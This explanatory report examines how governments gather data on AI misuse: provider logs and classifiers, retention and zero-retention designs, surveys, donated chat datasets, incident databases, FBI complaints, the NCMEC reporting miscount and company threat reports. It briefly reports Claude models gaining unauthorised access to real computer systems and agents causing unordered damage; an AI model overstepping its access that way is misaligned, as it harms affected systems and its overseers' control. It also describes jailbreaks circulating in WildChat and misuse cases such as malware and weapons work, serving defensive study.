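# How governments get data on AI misuse: surveys, incident reports and access to company logs

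## What usage and incident data are, and who holds them

AI misuse is the use of an AI system to cause harm, break the law or break the provider's rules. Examples include fraud, hacking into computer networks and planning violence. Usage data and incident data both provide information about misuse. Usage data are records or statistics of how people use an AI system, ranging from a single conversation to a half-yearly total. Incident data describe specific events in which an AI system contributed to harm or, under some definitions, nearly did.

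Providers, the companies that develop AI systems and offer them to others, hold most usage data. For example, OpenAI is the provider of ChatGPT and Anthropic is the provider of Claude. Governments see little of what these companies hold. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) argued in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that tests before release cannot make up for this, because the risks depend on how people use a system. To learn more, a government can survey the public, read incident databases, rely on what companies choose to publish, require them to report, demand their records, or arrange for independent researchers to examine them. All of these methods except surveys depend on someone having made records at the time and kept them.

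### From prompt to report

Suppose a person with an ordinary ChatGPT account spends several evenings asking for help with an attack on a public official. The provider's servers store each message (the prompt) and each reply (the output), along with the time and the account. This stored record is the log. Only the user and the company can read it unless a government agency makes a legal demand.

Software then checks the text. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists the tools, including classifiers (programs that sort text into categories, such as threatening or harmless) and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes layered checks, with fast filters that screen each exchange as it happens, slower classifiers that re-examine whatever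 the filters flag, and periodic scans of accumulated logs. The periodic scans matter in this example because each of the planner's messages may look innocent alone. A check can create a new record, typically a score or a category label, which also stays inside the company.

When a check flags a conversation, a trained reviewer at OpenAI reads it in context and decides whether to dismiss the flag, act on it or pass it up for closer study. That decision becomes part of the record. A flag can also extend how long a company keeps data. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company keeps the prompts and outputs of a flagged consumer chat for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven. Reports from users and others can also start a review, according to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026). These reports help because automated detection misses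 some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than monitoring software, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents were service faults, so the share for misuse may be quite different.

If the reviewer finds a serious breach, OpenAI closes the account, bans the user's other accounts and tries to stop the user from opening new ones. The user can appeal. The public learns at most the total number of banned accounts. For example, Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026 but did not break them down by type of violation.

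Most cases end there. OpenAI investigates a limited subset further, and it notifies the police when conversations point to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, even if the user has not specified a target, a method and a time. The police then hold a copy of whatever OpenAI sent. It is hard for outsiders to tell how often this happens, because OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives figures for government requests and child-safety reports, but none for the cases of planned violence that OpenAI reports to the police on its own initiative.

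Reports of child sexual abuse material follow a separate route. US law requires providers to report apparent cases to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes them to the police. OpenAI filed 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026 and Anthropic filed 15,079. OpenAI explains in its child-safety reporting that it may file several reports on one user and that follow-up reports add to its total, so the total is not a count of offenders.

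Safety regulators are the last to learn of a case, if they learn of it at all. They are told only when the event meets a legal definition, and most of these definitions require at least a death, grave damage or a catastrophic risk. If OpenAI bans and reports a user for planning harm, and no one has yet been hurt, a regulator would normally receive no report.

Many people use a model through a deployer, an organisation that builds the provider's system into its own product, rather than directly through the provider. Stein and colleagues give the example of Duolingo Max, a language-learning application that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4. The deployer deals with the user, while the company hosting the model processes the same traffic under an expectation of confidentiality. Either may hold only part of the data an investigator needs. With an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, a cloud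 company may still host the model and have some record of its use, but if a person runs it on private hardware, no company has a log.

### What each kind of data can show

The records along this path differ a good deal in what they can prove, as do the surveys and statistics that people compile separately.

| Kind of data | Usual holder | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
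| Survey answer | The statistics office or pollster that asked | How many people say they use AI, and for what, across all providers | Misuse that people conceal; what the system actually produced |
| Aggregate usage statistic | Provider, and the public if the provider publishes it | Scale and growth; use by sector, region or purpose | Any single case; extreme accounts that disappear into an average |
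| Flagged conversation | Provider | What the user asked, how the system answered, what the reviewer decided | Misuse that the classifiers missed; often, whether harm followed |
| Full log | Provider, deployer or business customer | The order of events, including patterns across sessions and accounts | Activity on another company's system; anything already deleted |
| Account and payment data | Provider or deployer | Who probably stands behind an account, and which accounts share details | What that person did with the system |
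| Incident report | Regulator or incident database | A harmful event, its consequences and a suspected cause | How common such events are; events that nobody noticed |

Legal practice distinguishes content (prompts and outputs) from non-content data such as account details. Governments ask OpenAI for non-content data far more often than for content, with 620 requests against 146 in the first half of 2026. They made another 28 requests in emergencies.

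### Who asks for the data

Government bodies have different interests in this data. A safety regulator wants to know what happened and why so that it can prevent a repeat, and it can often do this without the user's name. In California, developers of the most advanced models send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services. A privacy regulator supervises how companies handle personal data, and may want a provider to delete logs that a safety regulator would like it to keep.

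Police want evidence about a person. In its policy on government requests, OpenAI (2026) commits to disclosing user data only under valid legal process or in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. Intelligence agencies work under separate statutes and in greater secrecy. Anthropic, for example, reports the number of US national security demands after a one-year delay and only as a range, which was 0 to 99 for 2024. Independent researchers look for patterns across many users and cannot compel anyone to provide data. Stein and colleagues note that these researchers often have only public sources to work from, though some have built collections of conversations that users donated.

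An argument for sending monthly totals to a safety regulator does not justify sending conversations to the police.

### Retention, and what happens when nothing is kept

*Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) summarises an expert discussion at the Global Network Initiative, a body of companies, academics and civil-society groups concerned with privacy and free expression. One speaker said that a government can get data only if the company collected them, kept them and stored them in a form that links them to a user.

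Companies have good reasons to delete users' conversations, which can contain medical details or trade secrets and can be stolen if stored. Removing names helps less than it might seem. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive details from data that had supposedly been made safe. Banks, hospitals and law firms also owe their own clients confidentiality. But providers need to keep some conversations to catch misuse that unfolds over weeks.

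Companies usually compromise by keeping logs for a fixed period. OpenAI, for example, by default keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days on traffic through its API, the interface businesses use to connect their own software to its models. These logs may hold prompts, responses and classifier results, and OpenAI keeps them longer where the law requires it or where it needs them to prevent harm. Thirty days is short for a criminal investigation. If a fraud victim goes to the police after six weeks, the logs may well be gone. US agencies can ask a company to preserve data for 90 days while they seek a legal order, but the request covers only data that exists on the day it arrives.

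Under a zero data retention contract, the provider does not store a customer's prompts and outputs once it has answered the request. A regulator with a legal right to demand logs therefore cannot get those conversations, even if the provider complies fully. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) makes an exception for images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, advises buyers to ask whether "zero" also covers metadata, technical measurements and safety signals.

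In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about whether they could safely offer their strongest models with zero data retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) required data from those models to be stored for 30 days, starting on 9 June. Anthropic reasoned that sophisticated misuse runs across many sessions and accounts, so checking each exchange and immediately discarding it would miss the pattern. Regulated businesses objected, and Willing reports that Microsoft restricted its internal use of the models. In August OpenAI previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's rule. Within weeks Anthropic announced a comparable design and restored zero retention for eligible customers until the new design was ready.

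Both designs keep a log of conversations, but customers can store it on infrastructure they control, under their own encryption keys, while the provider's automated systems scan it for patterns. OpenAI receives each alert's category and severity but not the conversation's text. In the design described in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, flags go directly to the customer, whose staff review them. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers, for particular models, to investigate severe risks.

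For a government, this is better than having no records, but the records are now held by many customers instead of one provider, and a demand to the provider may produce only the alert. The arrangement suits a bank whose employee has lost a password, but it looks weaker when the customer is the wrongdoer. Much then depends on how carefully providers choose which customers are eligible.

### What counts as an incident

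A log may record misuse, harm from intense use, or a system failure. In misuse, a person sets out to do harm or breaks the rules. Harm from intense use falls on the user. For instance, someone in distress may talk to a chatbot for hours and feel worse afterwards, without breaking any rule. In a system failure, the AI acts wrongly by itself. For example, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents.

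Companies handle these categories differently. According to CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*, OpenAI does not automatically refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, but it may refer threats against other people. CADE also reports that OpenAI admitted its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. OpenAI says that by April 2026 it had strengthened its detection of warning signs across such conversations. The categories also require different evidence. An investigator of misuse needs links between accounts and people, while harm from intense use shows up in the length and frequency of sessions. For a system failure, the important record is what the AI did with the tools and permissions it had. One case can fall into more than one category, as when an attacker sets an AI agent to work and the agent goes on to do damage that nobody ordered.

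Definitions of "incident" differ. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses "AI incident" only for events that lead to actual harm, including injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property or the environment. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm an "AI hazard". The AI Incident Database is a public archive built from published sources. Its *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated, and the editors do not rule on whether the allegation is true. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) also includes near harm.

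The guide counts an event as a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage, and this has a large effect on misuse data. If a fraudster clones a relative's voice and a bank employee stops the transfer, the database counts a near harm. It usually doesn't count cases where a built-in safeguard worked as designed. A prompt blocked by the provider's own classifier would therefore normally stay out of the database, and under the OECD's terms it would be a hazard at most. Yet blocked attempts and closed accounts are a large part of what providers know about misuse. A provider can therefore ban millions of accounts in six months while the databases record few incidents involving its system, without either figure being wrong.

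### Why a count needs a denominator

Even with an agreed definition, a bare count cannot show whether misuse is becoming more common. The 11.4 million accounts that Anthropic banned in the first half of 2026 were nearly eight times the 1.45 million that Anthropic (2026) had reported for the previous half-year. Leaving wrongful bans aside, the number depends on three quantities:

bans = accounts × share of accounts that break the rules × share of rule-breakers the provider catches

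Anthropic's figures don't include the total number of accounts or an estimate of how much misuse it misses, so the rise in bans could have several explanations. If the number of accounts doubled and detection became twice as good, bans would quadruple even if users behaved as before. Wrongful bans may explain a little of the rise, since successful appeals went from 1,700 out of 52,000 (about 3%) to 42,000 out of 398,000 (about 11%). The bans also cover people who used Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it, which is weak evidence of harm.

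The numerator is also hard to count. In the AI Incident Database, ten news articles about one fraud count as ten reports but one incident. Sidhu and colleagues list it as an unsolved question whether a failure that recurs across many deployments of one model is one incident or many.

For the denominator, Stein and colleagues include the number of users and the total volume of use among the figures that governments could start requesting, though they concede that such data are coarse. The best denominator depends on the harm. The number of accounts is reasonable for fraud by individuals, but less so when one person opens hundreds of accounts. For AI agents, which may work for hours on a single instruction, the number of tasks or hours of operation would probably measure exposure better than the number of users.

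## The case for public measurement: surveys, donated chat logs and incident databases

A government that relies on providers' published totals cannot check them and may not notice when a provider leaves out an awkward figure. This is the main reason for governments to collect some facts themselves. Stein and colleagues add that voluntary cooperation depends on goodwill, so officials may learn most about the companies most willing to talk. They could know least about the companies with the worst misuse.

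Public measurement can also capture misuse that no single provider can see in full. If Anthropic bans a fraudster, he may move to ChatGPT and then to an open-weight model on his own computer, and each company sees at most what he did on its own service. His victims can report their losses to the police or a survey interviewer, whichever models he used.

Governments already gather this sort of data in other fields. The UK's Office for National Statistics receives aggregated data from payment companies, and the Digital Economy Act 2017 lets it compel businesses to answer particular surveys. Stein and colleagues suggest a cheap start for AI: officials who already catalogue AI risks, such as the UK's Central AI Risk Function, could collect public reports of harm. They also argue that demands on companies work best when a government knows enough to ask for specific data. Even a rough public count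 may be useful if it helps a regulator decide where to look.

The argument for public measurement is persuasive but incomplete. In practice, several public sources depend on AI companies more than they appear to, and most provide weaker data on misuse than on ordinary use.

### Official surveys

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey is one of the largest surveys of AI use. It has a sample of about 1.2 million businesses, and the Bureau contacts part of the sample every two weeks. The survey originally asked whether a business had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% two years later. In late 2025 the Bureau widened the question to cover any business function, and the reported share rose sharply, so figures from before and after the change are not directly comparable.

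Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, includes AI in its annual surveys of businesses and households. In 2025, 20% of EU enterprises with at least ten employees used AI, up from 13.5% a year earlier. About a third of people aged 16 to 74 had used a generative AI tool in the previous three months. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, found that 41% of internet users aged 16 and over had used generative AI in 2024, up from 31% in 2023.

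These surveys measure adoption well because they cover users of every provider and the agencies repeat them. None includes a question about whether the respondent has used AI to defraud someone, break into a network or make abusive images, and few people would admit it to a statistics office anyway. The headline figures are also a poor measure of how heavily AI is used, because a firm where one employee tried a chatbot counts the same as a firm that runs thousands of AI agents.

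Some surveys from outside government ask how often people use AI. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) cites one from October 2025 in which 35% of US adults aged 18 to 49 used AI tools for mental health support at least once a week. In another, from spring 2025, 52% of US teenagers regularly used AI companions, systems designed for conversations that feel personal. But "at least once a week" groups someone who asks one question a week with someone who talks to a chatbot for six hours a day. The most extreme users are also too rare for an ordinary sample to include many of them.

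Surveys are a more promising way to count victims. Mengesha and colleagues suggest combining census figures with survey data on scams to estimate how many people are exposed to voice-clone fraud. They also argue that once a harm is common enough to show up across a population, as with non-consensual sexual deepfakes, prevalence surveys work better than incident reports. A few standing questions in national crime surveys would probably cost little, and would reach people who never complain to anyone.

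### Conversations that users agree to publish

A survey depends on what people say about their use. A logging programme records the use itself, with the user's consent.

The best-known example is *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024). The researchers put two chatbots on the website Hugging Face, one running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the other on GPT-4. Anyone could use them free and without an account if they agreed to have their data collected and shared, and then confirmed that choice. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the researchers collected 1.04 million conversations from 204,736 IP addresses. They removed names, phone numbers and similar details, then released the text with the time, the user's country and state, and a scrambled version of the IP address, which lets other researchers link conversations that probably came from the same person.

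*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations collected from 210,479 IP addresses between April and August 2023. They came from a website where people could chat with 25 AI models for free and compare them side by side. The researchers obtained consent through the site's terms of use and regularly published a ranking of the models to keep people interested. Nearly half of the conversations were with Vicuna-13B, a small open-weight model, and fewer than 1% were with GPT-4, so the dataset does not reflect how most people used chatbots, even in 2023.

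Zhao and colleagues ran two classifiers over WildChat to measure how much of the text was harmful. Of users' messages, 10.46% were flagged by at least one classifier, but only 3.73% were flagged by both. Zheng and colleagues did the same for LMSYS-Chat-1M with OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged something in 54,427 conversations, or about 5%. They also found many potentially harmful conversations that the tool had missed.

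Neither percentage is a rate of misuse. The classifiers detect sexual, hateful, threatening or violent language, and 88.51% of the WildChat messages that OpenAI's tool flagged were sexual. Much of this sexual content is probably fiction. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) examined more than 500,000 English-language WildChat conversations and found that over a third involved generating fiction, including erotica, with a group of very active users dominating. An erotic story may break a provider's rules, but it is very different from fraud. Both classifiers would probably also miss a politely worded request for a phishing email.

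WildChat is more informative about jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Zhao and colleagues searched the logs for seven jailbreaks that had circulated online. One appeared 3,903 times but came from only 211 users, an average of about 18 times each. The chatbot's replies to it were flagged as toxic in 62% of cases. A government could learn from this, without asking OpenAI, that people share working jailbreaks and that a small group uses them repeatedly.

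WildChat's users are an unusual group, however. About 30% of their IP addresses were in Russia, mainland China and Hong Kong, where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT, so free and anonymous access probably attracted people who could not get it otherwise. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared users in a later and larger release, WildChat-4.8M, with about 12,000 randomly sampled users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, and found that the WildChat users most resembled Copilot's most active users. Many of the conversations in the later release were thousands of near-identical prompts for jobs such as translation, which suggests that people were running scripts to get free access to the model.

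Researchers then have to clean the data, which can remove the users a misuse investigator would want to see. Hicke and Tomlinson excluded addresses that were likely to be shared networks, including any with more than 161 conversations. This removed only 3,099 addresses, fewer than 0.2% of the total, but about 677,000 conversations, roughly a fifth. The exclusion makes sense in a study of typical users, but it could easily have removed anyone misusing the chatbot on a large scale, along with university networks and scripts.

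The main public version of WildChat-4.8M also leaves out the text most relevant to misuse. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that the dataset's creators removed 1.54 million toxic conversations, about a third of the full set, leaving 3.2 million.

It is unclear whether WildChat is still collecting conversations. In 2024, Zhao and colleagues planned to continue, but the 4.8M release ends on 31 July 2025, and in September 2026 the dataset page *sharetrawl* (2026) still listed that as WildChat's end date. LMSYS-Chat-1M covers only five months of 2023.

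Newer collections gather conversations that people have made public through a chatbot's "share" link. The *sharetrawl* collection holds 244,484 of them from nine platforms, and its maintainers update it weekly. *ShareChat* (2025), an earlier collection, found toxic content in roughly 3% to 4% of shared conversations from Perplexity and 11% to 13% of those from Grok. These sources are more current than WildChat and allow comparison between companies, but they are probably worse for studying crime, since a person planning a fraud has no reason to publish the conversation.

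### Databases built from news reports

News-based databases avoid the problem of consent, because journalists and courts have already made the information public. Providers also have no control over what goes into them. By mid-2026 the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

Most of that difference probably comes from how the two organisations gather material. People submit articles to the AI Incident Database, and human editors check them. Mengesha and colleagues report that 123 named contributors supplied 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, so its coverage depends heavily on what a fairly small group reads. The OECD takes clusters of articles from a news service and uses language models to sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated material. Its software uses a rolling four-day window, so an article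 that appears a week after the first reports can be counted as a separate incident. The monitor also picks up articles about general trends rather than single events.

An event has to get through several stages to reach either database. Someone must notice the harm and recognise that AI was involved. A record must survive and reach someone willing to report it, the database must pick up that report, and the event must fit the database's definition. Mengesha and colleagues count six stages and argue that the biases at each one multiply. If half of the cases that reached each stage got through it, fewer than 2 in 100 would reach the database. The cases that get through tend to be sudden, dramatic and reported in English.

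Mengesha and colleagues tested the databases on one type of harm: conversations in which a chatbot encouraged a US user's suicidal thoughts or failed to discourage them. This harm comes mostly from intense use rather than misuse, but the same difficulties would arise with fraud. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025 in the AI Incident Database, and eight for 2024 and 77 for 2025 in the OECD's monitor. After they removed duplicates and general articles from the OECD results, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

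They then estimated the real number of such conversations by multiplying the number of US chatbot users by the share who show signs of suicidal planning and by the share of replies that fall short. This gave about 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The estimate is rough, but even if it were a hundred times too high, the databases would have recorded only a tiny fraction of the cases. The risk in each relevant conversation also appears to have fallen even as the total harm grew, because relevant conversations of every kind roughly tripled, from about 4 million to 12 million.

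For a government, the weakness of this estimate is that its two crucial shares were figures OpenAI had chosen to publish, which the researchers then applied to every other chatbot. Google had published nothing comparable for Gemini by May 2026. An independent estimate of the harm was possible only because OpenAI had volunteered its data.

Misuse is even harder to measure. Attackers hide their activity and most failed attacks go unreported, so there is often no good figure for either the harm or the number of attempts. When Mengesha and colleagues applied their method to cyberattacks and deepfake scams, they could not establish whether the risk was rising or falling. They reached an answer for voice-clone fraud only by using a weak proxy for the number of people targeted. Sidhu and colleagues note that other high-risk industries routinely track near misses, but no widely adopted system does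 this for AI. Incident databases still provide a minimum count and detailed cases, but they can't support a claim that misuse has doubled.

### Complaints to the FBI

Complaint statistics come directly from people who believe they are victims of a crime. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), its Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.9 billion. The FBI labelled 22,364 of the complaints, about 2%, as AI-related. These complaints accounted for $893 million in reported losses, about 4% of the total.

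The average loss in an AI-related complaint was therefore about $40,000, roughly twice the overall average. AI may make fraud more profitable, or people who lose a lot of money may look harder at how it happened and so be more likely to find out that AI was involved. The published totals aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Victims can report only what they noticed. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), a trade-press account of the report, notes that complaints mentioning AI accounted for $632 million of the more than $8.6 billion lost to investment fraud. The real share is probably higher, because a victim who receives a well-written message cannot tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. When the FBI contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment scams in 2025, 78% did not yet know they were being scammed.

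Figures from later years should be somewhat easier to compare, because the 2025 report was the first in the centre's 25 years to give AI its own section. But a rise in AI-related complaints could still mean that the public has become better at recognising deepfakes. Complaints will also seldom identify which company's model the criminal used, which is what a regulator of AI providers would most want to know.

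### The hotline count that misled

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) takes reports from companies and the public through its hotline, the CyberTipline. It began counting reports connected with generative AI in 2023. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives totals of 4,700 such reports for 2023, 67,000 for 2024 and 1.5 million for 2025. For several months, many people took these figures to show a sharp rise in AI-generated abuse images.

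In July 2025 the New York Times reported that the hotline had received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of the year, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet. Pfefferkorn recounts in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* (CSAM is child sexual abuse material) that other news reports repeated the claim, and that a press release for a US Senate bill cited the article as evidence that AI-generated material had proliferated. But 380,000 of the 485,000 reports came from Amazon, and in January 2026 Bloomberg established that none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated images.

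Amazon used hash-matching to look for known abuse images in public web data before training AI models on it. When the software found a possible match, Amazon removed the file and sent a report. The reporting form had a single "Generative AI" checkbox, which companies ticked for different things, including AI-generated images, attempts to make them, and existing images in training data.

Amazon sent 1,098,047 reports from this scanning in 2025. NCMEC said that they contained no actionable information, and told Pfefferkorn that they included neither the image nor its digital fingerprint. The police could do almost nothing with them. In a letter to the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, Amazon (2026) said that human reviewers had since found 99.60% of the reports to be false positives. Amazon confirmed 4,376 and retracted the other 1,093,671.

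Amazon had deliberately set its software to flag too much so that it wouldn't miss anything. That is reasonable for cleaning training data, where a false alarm means discarding one file, but it's a poor choice for sending reports to a crime hotline if nobody checks them first.

The remaining reports from 2025 still describe a serious problem, though a different one from the headline. NCMEC lists more than 7,000 reports of users making or possessing AI-generated abuse material, and more than 30,000 of users trying to make it by uploading a file and typing instructions. About 145,000 more involved people using AI tools on an abuse file without a text prompt. In more than 133,000 others, NCMEC could not tell how AI had been involved.

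Pfefferkorn blames Amazon for flooding the hotline with reports it could have explained in a few sentences, and NCMEC for a form that made different cases look the same. NCMEC replied that it had begun to modernise its reporting system, but that reports could only be as good as the information companies chose to give. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) noted that Amazon also helps to fund NCMEC and holds a seat on its board. There is no evidence that these ties delayed the correction, but they are uncomfortable for a body whose statistics inform legislation.

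Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC's own staff identified more than 158,000 submitted images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies had marked only about 11,000. This independent check was more careful than Amazon's reports and more complete than the other companies' labels. NCMEC could do it because it had the files to examine, which it did not have in the Amazon case.

### When collection stops

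Few of these programmes have been cut. The FBI and NCMEC publish more about AI than they did in 2023, and the Census Bureau widened its AI question instead of dropping it. The clearest documented interruption is in WildChat, where Zhao and colleagues suspended the GPT-4 chatbot from July to October 2023 because of its cost. A logging programme can be fragile when researchers must pay an AI company for every conversation they record.

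The longer-term danger is easier to see in US drug policy. Household surveys of drug use miss many of the heaviest users, who may be homeless, in jail or unwilling to talk to an interviewer. The National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, tried to reach them through the Arrestee Drug Abuse Monitoring programme (ADAM), which began in 1987 under an earlier name. Interviewers went into local jails and asked people who had recently been arrested what drugs they used and how they bought them. They also requested a urine sample so that researchers could check the answers.

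The institute stopped ADAM after the 2003 round, when its budget fell. The White House drug policy office revived it in 2007, but in only ten places, down from more than thirty. The office cut the number to five in 2012 and ended the programme after 2013, again to save money. Researchers at the RAND Corporation had relied on ADAM to estimate how many Americans used heroin, cocaine and methamphetamine heavily, and they had to extrapolate for later years. Officials lost their best source of data on heavy users at about the time illicit fentanyl began to spread through the US heroin supply, making the drugs those people took far more dangerous.

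ADAM covered only people the police had arrested, and in its last years only a handful of areas, but it reached people whom a larger household survey would still have missed. A comparable programme for AI might interview people arrested for fraud or computer crime about the tools they had used, and ask permission to check their chat histories. It would be small and probably expensive per interview, which would make it an easy target for budget cuts. A government that wanted to track changes in misuse over a decade would have to protect the funding from the start, because it could not go back and interview people arrested in the missing years.

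## The case for voluntary disclosure by AI companies

The main argument for relying on companies to tell governments about AI misuse is that a model's provider can read what a user typed, while an interviewer has to ask a jailed hacker how he used the model and hope for an honest answer. For example, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket. Within hours of test-firing the rocket, the group returned to ask Claude why the test had apparently failed. No survey or complaints hotline would have detected this work, and investigators have usually reconstructed such weapons programmes from recovered hardware and public sources.

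Companies also employ people who can interpret the logs. The cases in Anthropic's report involve malware, virology and flight control, and the conversations are in languages including Bengali, Chinese and Farsi. Few regulators have staff who could read them all.

Providers also have a commercial reason to stop abuse. Several of the criminals Anthropic caught had stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use Claude, from its customers and were running attacks at those customers' expense. A provider that ignored this would soon lose business. The incentive is weaker when abusers pay for their own use and harm only people who aren't the provider's customers.

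Voluntary sharing can also be fast. One Russian-speaking attacker targeted about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, using much the same technique each time. A warning could only help the other targets within those four days, which is too little time for a legislature to act. A company can also start reporting a new kind of misuse as soon as it sees one. Anthropic added conventional weapons to its reports in 2026 without waiting for a change to a reporting form.

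### How a company makes a threat report

Anthropic's report covers activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and large-scale copying of Claude's outputs to train rival models. Anthropic says the cases are the most notable and novel it found and aren't typical misuse, so they show what people have managed to do with Claude but not how often it happens.

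Cases often begin when software detects misuse. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to study the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain. The proposed research would have made the virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Other cases start outside the company. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russia's Wagner mercenary group.

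Analysts then look beyond the flagged request. The chikungunya application appeared to come from civilian researchers, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. The platform sent its traffic through a zero data retention service, which hid the content. But its developers used accounts outside that service for their own programming, and they discussed their customers there. If the developers had been more careful, Anthropic would probably have learned much less.

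The next step is to link accounts that belong to the same people. Investigators look for shared internet addresses, payment details, email addresses and habits. OpenAI (2025) described a ChatGPT account registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. Anthropic connected about 70 fake news sites to a single Claude account because the sites shared a hosting setup. Linking can also draw in harmless activity. Anthropic tied nine accounts to a Russian team building software for attack drones, and the team had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work.

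Attribution means working out who is behind the accounts. Iranian propagandists hid their location with VPNs and foreign phone numbers, but they repeatedly told Claude where they worked, and Anthropic checked what they said against public sources. Anthropic is less certain in other cases. It has only medium confidence that a contractor for the Chinese government ran one operation monitoring dissidents, and it could not tie an anti-torpedo project to a specific organisation.

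The company then closes the accounts and uses what it learned to improve its detection. This may not stop the activity for long. The operator of the virologists' platform was back within days. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Anthropic banned him, but the ban did not affect the system because it runs on local AI models.

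Finally, the company decides whom to tell. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with authorities and other companies "where appropriate". It told government authorities and the affected AI companies about the virologists' platform, and gave Apple and Google details of a network of fraudulent dating apps. It does not say which authorities it told about the platform or what data it gave them. An agency that has only the public report may know much less than one Anthropic briefed, even if it has an equally good reason to ask. Companies can also wrongly decide not to pass a case on, as critics say OpenAI did when it chose not to refer the Tumbler Ridge account to the police.

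### The study of 832 banned accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) looked for patterns across 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on hacking. They summarised what each account had done, extracted the techniques and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. This gave them 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

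Of the accounts studied, 560, or 67.3%, had used Claude to develop malware. An account was included only if its owner had broken the rules on hacking, Anthropic had noticed, and the account contained enough detail for the researchers to map its techniques. The 67.3% is therefore not a rate of misuse among Claude's users, or even among banned users.

If a service had 10 million users, 560 malware developers would be about one user in 18,000. The true rate would be higher, because the 832 accounts are only a subset of those Anthropic banned for hacking, and Anthropic will have missed others. The third filter may also have pushed the percentage up, because someone who spends weeks building malware leaves far more to classify than someone who asks for one phishing email.

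Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three components: how threatening the user appeared, how much Claude contributed, and the actual or potential impact. An account with working malware but no known victim can still score above zero, which it couldn't if the components were multiplied. The score therefore helps an investigator decide where to look first, but a high score doesn't mean that anyone was harmed.

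The share of accounts with a medium score or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of this. They think attackers' behavior also changed, because more of them were asking for help inside networks they had already broken into. Both explanations are plausible, and the published figures aren't enough to separate their effects.

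The study is more useful for comparing attackers with one another. Only 54 accounts used Claude for lateral movement (moving between machines inside a victim's network), and their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. The number of techniques an account used was only weakly related to its score. Other providers could use these findings to decide which requests to examine more closely, even without knowing how many people use Claude.

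### Reports from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

OpenAI's recent reports are narrower than Anthropic's, and most cover one or two operations. In August 2026 it acted against a scam campaign in Poipet, Cambodia. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* linked the campaign to romance fraud, fake investments and police impersonation. OpenAI's October report covered one Russian and one Iranian influence operation. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, the Russians ran a sham research organisation in Latin America whose local employees apparently did not know who they were working for. The Iranian operation placed nearly 100 articles in real media outlets under the names of seven invented journalists.

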